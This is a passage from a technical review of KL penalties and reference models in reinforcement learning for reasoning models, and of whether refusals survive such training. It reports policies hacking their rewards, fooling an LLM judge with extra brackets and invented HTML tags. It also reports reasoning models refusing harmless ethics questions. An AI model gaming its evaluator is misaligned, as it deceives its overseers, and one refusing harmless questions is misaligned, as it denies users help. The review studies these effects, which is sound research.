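| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resetting the reference gave large gains on summaries for three of the four models, but no consistent gain on AlpacaFarm. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure for the 1.5B model, resetting beat the fixed reference in only one of three attempts.

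Where resets did help, a weaker penalty couldn't replace them. No fixed β matched them for Pythia 1B. Keeping the first reference but lowering the coefficient to β/*i* in stretch *i* gives the same optimum as resets at every stage. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but still did worse than resets. In another comparison, a policy trained for 1,200 steps at β = 0.06 without resets and one trained for as long at β = 0.3 with them got similar scores from the ordinary reward model, but the reset policy scored much higher on the gold model.

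Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward. A policy that exploits a flaw in a reward model has often found a narrow peak, where slightly different text would score much worse even though a person would judge it about as good. The reward model is more likely to be right in flat regions, where small changes to the text hardly affect the score.

Their measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. The gradient grew just after each reset, while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current text. The next reset then moved the reference to this flatter region, and the penalty held the policy near it. The β/*i* schedule weakens the penalty but still pulls the policy toward the original model, so nothing keeps the policy in the good region it has reached.

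By the same explanation, resets should have less effect on DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Resets changed its results by less than 2 points in either direction. The timing of resets also matters, because the gradient shrinks only after the reward has stopped rising. Longer stretches between resets worked better, though 400 steps per reset took too much compute.

None of these reset experiments used a program to check answers. Rewards from such a program don't have the narrow peaks found in those from a learned reward model, so the explanation may not apply to reasoning training. The formal argument also assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete.

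### The arguments for using no reference

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a policy moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of thought. Other works make the same argument, which NVIDIA disputed for tuned models.

This shows that a strong penalty would get in the way, but a weak one might still be useful. A policy might need to change how it solves problems without changing how it ends a response or handles a harmful request. DAPO's results don't settle the matter either. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with the full recipe, but the paper attributes the gain to five other changes and doesn't test removing the penalty alone.

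In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. They add that dropping the KL penalty saves memory and computation and may improve performance.

For that last point they cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their runs were stable with no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, and both reward and response length rose steadily in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It probably helped that they updated the policy exactly once per batch of responses, so it never trained on text from an outdated copy of itself.

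All three projects started from Qwen2.5 base models, and a base model can be a poor reference. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. With that template, a penalty towards the base model would have pulled the policy towards a model that almost never answers correctly.

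Even without a reference, clipping discourages large changes to the policy within one batch. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01. Under the usual clipping range of 0.2, raising it above 0.012 in one batch doesn't improve the objective any further. At that rate, the token could reach a probability of 0.9 after 25 batches. DAPO widened the upper limit to 0.28, which would reduce this to 19 batches. Clipping therefore slows the policy's movement, which is part of what a frequently reset reference does, without limiting how far the policy moves over the whole run.

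### How well the arguments hold up

Dropping the reference saves computation, but often only a little. In one of Ackermann's maths experiments, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds on average and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Scoring the same responses with a reference of similar size should take less time than the update. Memory can matter more with a very large model, but Zhang and colleagues point out that when the reference is the policy from the last iteration, the training code can store its probabilities for the sampled text instead of keeping a second model in memory.

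Ackermann and colleagues also tested the argument about rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K, using either a program or Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had access to the correct answer, to judge correctness. The last column shows their own method, gradient regularisation, which discourages large gradients directly and needs no reference. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Judge of correctness | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
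|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's. When a language model judged the answers, the 1.5B policy collapsed without the penalty. Unpenalised policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Liu and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the researchers didn't tune β for this task, and their value of 0.05 is 50 times the coefficient in *DeepSeek-R1*.

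A reward computed by a program is harder to exploit, but training on it can still go wrong. The GSM8K reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format, and training the 0.5B model without regularisation optimised too much for format. On the hardest fifth of the MATH test, the accuracy of a 1.5B model trained without a penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it rose to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues did not run a KL penalty on MATH, so we don't know whether one would have helped.

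The strongest evidence against removing the penalty comes from very small models. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained two-layer transformers to reverse strings made from two symbols, rewarding them only when the whole string was right. GRPO got 14.5% of length-7 strings wrong with its KL penalty and 66.6% without it. At length 8, the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and on longer strings GRPO learned almost nothing without the penalty.

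Kaddour concludes that the penalty is GRPO's main source of stability when rewards are rare. However, Kaddour's runs made several passes over each batch of responses, which makes instability more likely, whereas *Open-Reasoner-Zero* made one policy update per batch. A large pretrained model also starts with a fair chance of solving many of its training problems. The result is therefore a reason for caution with very hard problems and heavily reused data, but it is weak evidence about ordinary maths training.

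Kaddour's own method is close to an extreme case of a moving reference. It takes the policy's probabilities for a group of responses, multiplies each by the exponential of its standardised score, and trains the policy to match the result. The only anchor is the copy of the policy that generated the responses. On strings of length 10, the error rate was 7.4% with this anchor and above 99% without it. So staying close to the previous policy can be essential even when nothing holds the policy near its original model.

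### Current practice

The table lists recipes whose developers have published these settings. All are from 2025 except the last, which is from 2026.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Reference | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Recent policy, replaced every 400 steps | 0.001 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo models | Ten base models | Not stated | 0.0001 or 0.001 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | None | 0 |
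| Oat-Zero-7B (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | None | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | None | 0 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (NVIDIA) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Recent policy, replaced when progress stalled | 0.0001 |
| OLMo 2 32B | DPO checkpoint | Starting checkpoint | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO checkpoint | None | 0 |
| AdvancedMathBench verifier | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | None | 0 |

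The last row describes a model that checks mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports training it with GRPO and no penalty. The reward came from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, so the argument from programmatic rewards doesn't apply. That judge is much larger than Ackermann's and may be harder to fool, but omitting the penalty here suggests that some developers now leave it out by default.

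Other recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, follows *DAPO* in removing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which studies programs that sometimes mark correct answers wrong, keeps the penalty at β = 0.001, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Among large models, Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as having removed the penalty and Kimi K2 as having kept it. They describe removal as the general trend for verifiable rewards and stability as the usual reason for keeping the penalty.

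The starting checkpoint doesn't fully predict whether developers use a KL penalty. NVIDIA's view is that a penalty suits models that already reason well, which would have favoured one for Olmo 3, but Ai2 dropped it. It's also hard to tell what the leading commercial developers do. *DAPO* says OpenAI's account of its o1 reasoning model leaves out the key training details, so published recipes may not represent the most capable models.

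### What remains of the first reference

After a reset, the KL penalty no longer uses the first reference, so that reference can affect later training only through what the policy has kept from it. As with R1-Zero's schedule, each new reference inherits any side effects of training, so they can build up.

Suppose the first reference refuses a harmful prompt 95% of the time, and training on maths has a side effect that acts like a small reward for complying. If the KL penalty is applied to this prompt, it balances that effect once the odds of a refusal have halved. With a fixed reference, the refusal rate therefore settles at about 90%. With five resets, the odds halve six times and the rate ends at about 23%. Starting from a safety-tuned reference that refuses 99% of the time, the rate after five resets would still be about 61%, but only because it started higher.

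If the policy starts from one model and uses another as its first reference, that reference may have almost no effect. For example, a policy that starts from an instruction-tuned model and trains for 400 steps under a weak penalty towards a base model will probably still be much closer to the instruction-tuned model at the first reset, after which the base model has no further role.

The developer's checks before a reset therefore matter. NVIDIA's validation set covered maths, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle. It had no test of refusals, so if the policy had begun to comply with harmful requests, NVIDIA could have made it the new reference without noticing.

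## Whether the reference or the starting checkpoint decides what survives

Most reasoning runs that use a KL penalty measure it from the checkpoint they start from. When the policy keeps its refusals, the penalty may have held it near the reference, or reinforcement learning may just leave a policy close to where it started. If the penalty is responsible, a developer should keep it and choose the reference carefully, but if the starting point is responsible, the developer should choose the starting checkpoint carefully and can probably do without a reference.

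### A theorem that credits the reference

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give the fullest argument for the first explanation. They treat a response as the result of two steps. The policy first picks a path, meaning a general pattern of response, and then writes the tokens. For a given prompt, each path *r* has a fixed probability *g*(*r*) of earning the reward and a fixed probability *s*(*r*) of being safe. By the closed-form optimum, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each path by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in safety is then

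$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]} .
$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an equality. The covariance is positive if higher-reward paths tend to be safer, and negative if they tend to be less safe. If safety and reward are independent across the reference's paths, the covariance is zero and the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the reference for any β.

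Independence is certain when every response earns the same reward, which is the case if a maths checker scores replies to a question about building a weapon. (The formula also assumes that training applies the penalty to that question, which a maths run does not do.)

Under the theorem, the KL penalty preserves the reference's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is safe. In the earlier example, a penalty towards a base model removed most of a policy's refusals. So the result supports using a KL penalty only when developers already have a safe reference.

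The theorem is fragile at small β when independence is only approximate. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference is equally likely to take a safe path that succeeds 50% of the time or an unsafe path that succeeds 51% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the safe path 47.5% of the time, slightly less than the reference's 50%. At β = 0.0001, the unsafe path's weight is $e^{100}$ times the safe path's, so the optimal policy almost never takes the safe path.

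Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound that doesn't require independence. The change in safety cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where χ² is another measure of how far the optimal policy is from the reference. This bound is of little use on hard problems. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the reference solves a problem 20% of the time. As β shrinks, χ² approaches 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, so the bound approaches 2, but a safety rate can never change by more than 1. In this limit, the bound is informative only for problems that the reference solves more than half the time.

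### Harmful responses before and after training

To test the theory, Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR-trained models with the models they started from. They used 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets, including 1,000 from I-BeaverTails. A HarmBench classifier labelled each response as harmful or not, and a second model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. For comparison, they also tested two models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

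The table gives the HarmBench results. The last column weights the published rates for the five sets by their number of requests.

| Starting checkpoint | Training | β | Harmful on I-BeaverTails (%) | Change over all requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | RLVR, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 0.0001 | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | RLVR, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 0.0001 | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
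| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | RLVR, maths (Cho) | 0.0001 | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code (CodeR1) | Not stated | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths (Cho) | 0.0001 | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths (Cho) | 0.001 | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | None | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | None | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |

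Cho and colleagues pooled the six RLVR models and found that the harmful-response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The two SFT models' rate rose by 24.8 points. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails, and that what matters is whether a program can verify the reward.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is large, but the pooled figure for RLVR is misleading because the two policies that began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B account for the whole decrease. In the other four policies, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.4 points. The 32B model's rise on I-BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is nearly four standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples. Across the 418 requests in the other four sets, its number of harmful responses hardly changed.

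The statistical test was also one-sided, so it could only detect whether RLVR had made the models more harmful on average. The p-value of 1.000 means that the pooled data gave no sign that it had. Showing that safety was unchanged would take an equivalence test. The researchers would choose a margin in advance, say 2 points, and check whether each model's confidence interval falls inside it, which the 32B model's would not.

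The decreases don't fit the theorem either, because it predicts that a policy held to an unsafe reference will stay equally unsafe. But they were small under the second evaluator, whose average score on I-BeaverTails fell from 2.90 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 2.86 and 2.76 for the two trained policies. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a policy can seem safer because its answers have become less useful. That may have happened to Cho and colleagues' policy, as its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 63.6% at the starting checkpoint to 57.8% after training.

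### Could the penalty have produced these results?

Even if RLVR left safety roughly unchanged, the study doesn't show that the reference was responsible. Every policy probably used its starting checkpoint as the reference, and Cho and colleagues report no run without a KL penalty.

Cho and colleagues also used very small coefficients, with β set to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. The theorem describes the optimum, and a short run with such a weak penalty doesn't come close to it. The 32B policy had ten times the β of the 7B policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet its harmfulness increased more. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if the penalty were protecting the model, though the difference in model size makes it weak evidence.

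The changes may be small for a simpler reason, which is that some of the policies learned very little. Cho and colleagues' GRPO runs changed accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of 500 MATH problems by at most 1 point. The two SFT models gained 10 points or more on the MATH problems, and their accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to between 53% and 60%. The SFT and GRPO models also learned from different data, so the comparison mixes the effects of the algorithm, the examples and the amount of learning.

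The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from Qwen2.5-7B is the best example of a policy that learned a lot without becoming much more harmful. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its harmful-response rate rose by 2.6 points. But it started from a base model, which had no dedicated safety training to lose.

The test also omits the chat format in which instruction-tuned models learn to refuse. Cho and colleagues put each request into a plain template with no system message or chat markers, and ended it with "Let's think step by step." The test may therefore understate how often these models refused before training, and it could miss a loss of refusals in ordinary use. They trained their own policies with the same template, which the SFT models may never have seen. They report that a different template changed the harmfulness scores of the 32B policy.

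### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give strong evidence for the second explanation, because their policies had no reference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some copies learned by GRPO with β set to zero, and others imitated correct examples, which for maths came from DeepSeek-R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each one's accuracy on the new task with its scores on six older benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

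As the GRPO policies improved at the new task, their scores on the older benchmarks stayed nearly constant. The supervised models' scores on those benchmarks fell much more. The difference was greatest in maths, where even small gains by the supervised models came with a sharp drop in their older scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting checkpoint, measured by the KL divergence on prompts from the new task. To study this more exactly, they trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In their language models, the divergence explained 71%.

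Further experiments tested which part of reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small. One candidate was the negative signal from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. But on the chemistry task, a method that generated its own answers and learned only from the correct ones forgot as little as GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The divergence therefore stays small because the policy learns from its own responses, which is called on-policy training. This mostly makes some of the policy's existing responses more common, whereas imitation can pull the policy towards text it would never have generated.

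*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically how imitation can harm a model even when every example is correct. It analyses a linear model that outputs a single token, where several tokens can express the same correct answer. If the examples use some of these tokens more than others, the model learns that preference, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this because its reward is the same for every correct token. The proof covers only this simple model and assumes that equally good tokens start out equally likely.

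None of these results concerns safety directly. The six older benchmarks in *RL's Razor* don't measure refusals, and its language model had only 3 billion parameters. Staying close to the starting checkpoint may protect refusals less well than general knowledge, because a small change to the first few tokens can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

### The same prediction from two theories

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem that, when compared with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, shows why ordinary experiments can't separate the two explanations. Suppose a policy generates many answers, keeps only the correct ones and learns to reproduce them. These answers follow the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers, which has the smallest KL divergence from the policy of any distribution that is always right. Under certain conditions, repeating the procedure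 leads to the fully correct policy closest to the starting checkpoint.

As the penalty coefficient β shrinks, the optimum that Dymetman describes approaches the reference restricted to correct answers. Without a penalty, training ideally leads to the starting checkpoint restricted in the same way. These endpoints are identical when the same model is both the reference and the starting checkpoint.

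Real training can depart from both. The theorem in *RL's Razor* requires the policy to match its own correct answers almost perfectly at each round, but an ordinary update is one small step. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt and adjusts a separate score for each. Two answers are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.6. Under the theorem, the odds between the two correct answers stay at 3 to 1. If the policy instead follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the score of the more likely correct answer at first rises three times as fast as the other correct answer's. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the odds are about 24 to 1.

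A KL penalty towards the starting checkpoint would eventually bring the odds back to 3 to 1, though very slowly at β = 0.0001. The reference can therefore undo side effects of training, which a good starting checkpoint alone can't do.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem that policies stay near their starting checkpoint.

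### Removing the penalty and keeping the start

A more direct test is to hold the starting checkpoint fixed and remove the reference. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Retaining by Doing* with instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then tested it on the tasks it hadn't trained on, including maths and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

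GRPO improved performance on the target task without a noticeable average drop on the others. The balance between gains and losses was similar whether the KL coefficient β was 0.05 or 0, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Cho and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 for their 7B policies, which is 500 times smaller than 0.05. If removing the larger penalty usually makes little difference, the smaller one probably didn't preserve the safety of those policies.

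However, Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop across all the other tasks. A policy could lose some of its refusals, and an improvement at maths could hide that loss in the average. The result is therefore good evidence about forgetting in general but weaker evidence about safety.

The exception for Llama models may be important. In Ai2's sweep of β for *Tulu 3*, which also used Llama models and included training on instruction following, smaller penalties usually led to lower average scores. The penalty may matter more for some models and tasks than for others, but two cases are too few to tell which.

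In these experiments, the source of the training text mattered more than the penalty. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers written by the starting checkpoint, and these models still forgot more than GRPO policies with similar gains on the target task. This is surprising because such answers follow the starting checkpoint's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the distribution that the theorem in *RL's Razor* recommends. One possible reason is that a model trained repeatedly on a limited set of answers starts to memorise them, and so moves away from the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting.

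Chen and colleagues also used a simulation to explain why learning from its own responses should help a model. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the policy had a single peak that had to move from the old knowledge to the new task, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation, reducing overlap with the old peak by 0.70 compared with 0.64. When the policy started with two peaks, reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other almost untouched, while imitation reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. The protection thus depends on the model keeping its old behaviour separate from what it is learning. Whether a language model's refusals are separate from its maths in this way would need to be tested.

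Other results also suggest that a policy trained without a penalty need not drift indefinitely. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert shows a run in which Ai2 trained an OLMo 2 7B base model with GRPO at β = 0. Over about a million responses, the KL divergence from the base model rose, then levelled off and fluctuated. He also describes a study by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate from images and then had to follow directions in a different form. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

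The same lecture gives a reason for caution about large modern runs. Models that use tools may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and developers often update the policy while older copies are still generating responses, so the training text no longer comes from the current policy. In TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study this kind of training, so it's unclear how much of the protection provided by on-policy learning would remain.

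A penalty is clearly useful when the training text pulls the model away from its original behaviour, as it did when Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples. RLVR on maths doesn't pull the model that way, so the starting checkpoint's behaviour is more likely to survive without a penalty.

### How quickly a weak penalty acts

If the starting checkpoint and the reference disagree, which one decides the result should depend on β and the length of training. In the earlier example, the policy refuses a harmful prompt 95% of the time and its base reference refuses it 10% of the time, so their log-odds of refusal differ by 5.1. If training does apply the penalty to that prompt, the penalty initially acts like a reward of 5.1β for complying.

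At β = 0.001, this is a reward of about 0.005, while a correct maths answer gets 1. If a change that raises the reward by 1 takes 100 steps to learn, losing the refusals would take about 20,000 steps, nearly twice the length of the R1-Zero run. At β = 0.1, it would take about 200 steps. These estimates are crude and probably too low, because the pull weakens as the policy approaches the reference, and GRPO's scaling of rewards within each group usually further weakens the penalty relative to the task reward.

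On this estimate, the starting checkpoint determines what survives in most current reasoning runs, which use a β of 0.001 or less. The reference starts to matter when β is around 0.1, or in very long runs that keep the same reference throughout.

### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would use different models as the starting checkpoint and the reference, then swap them. None of the studies discussed here both does this and measures refusals, though a few make part of this comparison. Chen and colleagues compared using the starting checkpoint as the reference with using no reference. *ARMOR* tried two references for what appears to be one policy, but reported only training stability and maths performance.

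In a toy setting with three-token sequences and 27 possible outputs, Dymetman kept the reference fixed and changed the starting point. With a very small β, training from the reference itself collapsed onto few answers, even though the model could represent the ideal solution. Starting the same training from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. At least in a model this small, the starting point can change the outcome even when the reference and β stay the same.

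The models that Cho and colleagues tested would suit a full experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the same size and belong to the same family, so they should share a tokenizer, and both are good at maths. But their harmful-response rates on I-BeaverTails are 14.3% and 62.6%. The table shows the approximate percentages that each explanation predicts after maths training.

| Starting checkpoint | Reference | If the start decides | If the reference decides |
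|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Instruct | 14 | 14 |
| Instruct | Math | 14 | 63 |
| Math | Instruct | 63 | 14 |
| Math | Math | 63 | 63 |
| Instruct | None | 14 | No prediction |
| Math | None | 63 | No prediction |

The second and third rows distinguish between the two explanations. The other four are controls, needed because maths training may itself change the rates. In the two existing runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rate ended at 53% and 38%, although both explanations predict 63%.

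With 1,000 requests, the standard error of a difference between two runs is about 2 points, so even a partial shift towards the reference would be clear. Researchers would need to repeat the four combinations that have a reference at several values of β, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With three random seeds, the whole grid comes to 42 runs. They should compare policies at equal maths accuracy, since a policy can also keep its original behaviour by learning nothing. They should also send the harmful requests in both a chat format and a plain one, and leave the marker that ends the assistant's turn out of the penalty, because the two models may treat it very differently.

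At β = 0.001, the policies would most likely stay close to their starting checkpoints in every row. The outcome at β = 0.1 is harder to predict. The penalty would be strong enough to change how the policy writes about maths, but the training prompts would contain no harmful requests, so any change in refusals would have to carry over from the maths training.

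## Whether a penalty measured on maths and code prompts protects refusals

The experiment just described would train on maths problems and then test the policies on harmful requests. Most published reasoning runs have the same mismatch. GRPO estimates the KL divergence only from responses to training questions, so a harmful request affects the penalty only if it is one of those questions.

Reasoning datasets contain almost no such requests. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used 10,000 examples from a corpus of distilled reasoning, and a keyword search flagged only 146. Nearly all of these were chemistry or science problems that mentioned ricin. *DeepSeek-R1* lists its reasoning prompts as 26,000 maths problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and at least 17,000 programming tasks.

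Leaving out clipping and GRPO's scaling, the objective is an average over prompts:

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_{q}P(q)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}[r(q,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big),
$$

where *P*(*q*) is the share of training that uses prompt *q*. If that share is zero for a harmful prompt, the policy's response to it appears nowhere in the sum. Two policies that behave identically on maths and code get the same score, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other complies with them all. This is true for every β and every reference. The earlier calculations, in which a base reference removed refusals and a safety-tuned one restored them, apply only if training includes harmful prompts.

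### Protection through shared weights

A penalty measured on maths prompts can also affect refusals, because the network uses the same weights for both. Consistent with this, a toy model might have two weights, *u* and *v*, with maths behaviour that depends on *u* + *v* and a tendency to refuse that depends on *u* alone. If maths training raises the sum by 1, gradient steps raise each weight by 0.5, which also shifts the tendency to refuse by 0.5. A penalty that limits the rise in the sum to 0.4 limits that shift to 0.2. But if something else in training raised *u* by 3 and lowered *v* by 3, the penalty would be zero because maths behaviour would not change, even though the tendency to refuse would shift by 3.

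So the penalty protects refusals only if the changes that damage them also show up in maths responses, and only to that extent. This is a particular problem for the safety-tuned reference. The model in *SAVeR$^2$* looked like a good reference because it differed from its base model on safety prompts and hardly at all on general ones. In a run on maths prompts alone, choosing it over the base model would barely change the penalty.

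Some protection does carry over in experiments. Kaczér and colleagues removed over 90% of broad misalignment with a KL penalty measured only on the narrow training examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless summaries, and constraining the first few tokens of each summary greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated requests. In both cases, the training data probably affected the same behaviour that the safety tests measured. Fine-tuning on summaries, for example, teaches a model to start answering at once, whereas refusing requires it not to.

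In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH or on TACO, a set of programming problems, with a KL penalty towards the original model measured on the same prompts. They measured how far the models had moved on 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. The table covers 112 comparisons with the original models. A result counts as equivalent if it passed a statistical test for a change of less than 5 points. The comparisons missing from the last two columns were inconclusive.

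| β | Average absolute change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The penalty clearly reduced the change in behaviour that the training data didn't cover, but even the largest coefficient left about half of that change, and the smallest did almost nothing. Some of the reduction may have come from the models learning less maths and code. The penalty reversed improvements as well as damage, as we'd expect from a pull towards the original model.

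Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average internal activations on prompts that call for refusal and on prompts that don't. Training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH reduced this distance to 87% of its original value with β = 0.05, and to 92% with a higher β. Across the trained models, a larger distance was strongly correlated with more refusals (*r* = 0.81), though it doesn't guarantee them.

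These were supervised runs. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is less encouraging, since OLMo 2 32B became less safe when it was trained only on maths and checkable constraints, even with a KL penalty.

### Refusals after reasoning training

Whether refusals need protecting depends partly on how a model learns to reason. Elcock and colleagues also trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Behaviour changed by 1.53 points on average, compared with 4.96 points after supervised fine-tuning. In 60 comparisons with the original models, 47 showed equivalent behaviour and only three showed a clear shift, all in Llama-3.1-8B. One of those shifts was an improvement in refusing jailbreaks. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found small average increases in harmful responses in the policies that started from instruction-tuned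 models. However, Elcock and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as anchored by a KL penalty, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of learning from the policy's own responses.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. It compares released reasoning models, grouped by training method, with instruction-tuned ones. The figures are percentages, averaged over the models in each group.

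| Test | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | GRPO | Distilled from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless ethics question | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Declines a question about events after its training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Toxicity with a neutral system prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |

On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled ones. In the table, the distilled models attempted more questions they couldn't know the answer to but refused far more harmless ethics questions, so refusals didn't simply become rarer.

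The GRPO column is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. One of its models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, began reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitation. Kini and colleagues report that on toxicity prompts with a neutral system prompt, DeepScaleR's divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 346 and the distilled model's was 357. So most of DeepScaleR's divergence was probably there before reinforcement learning began.

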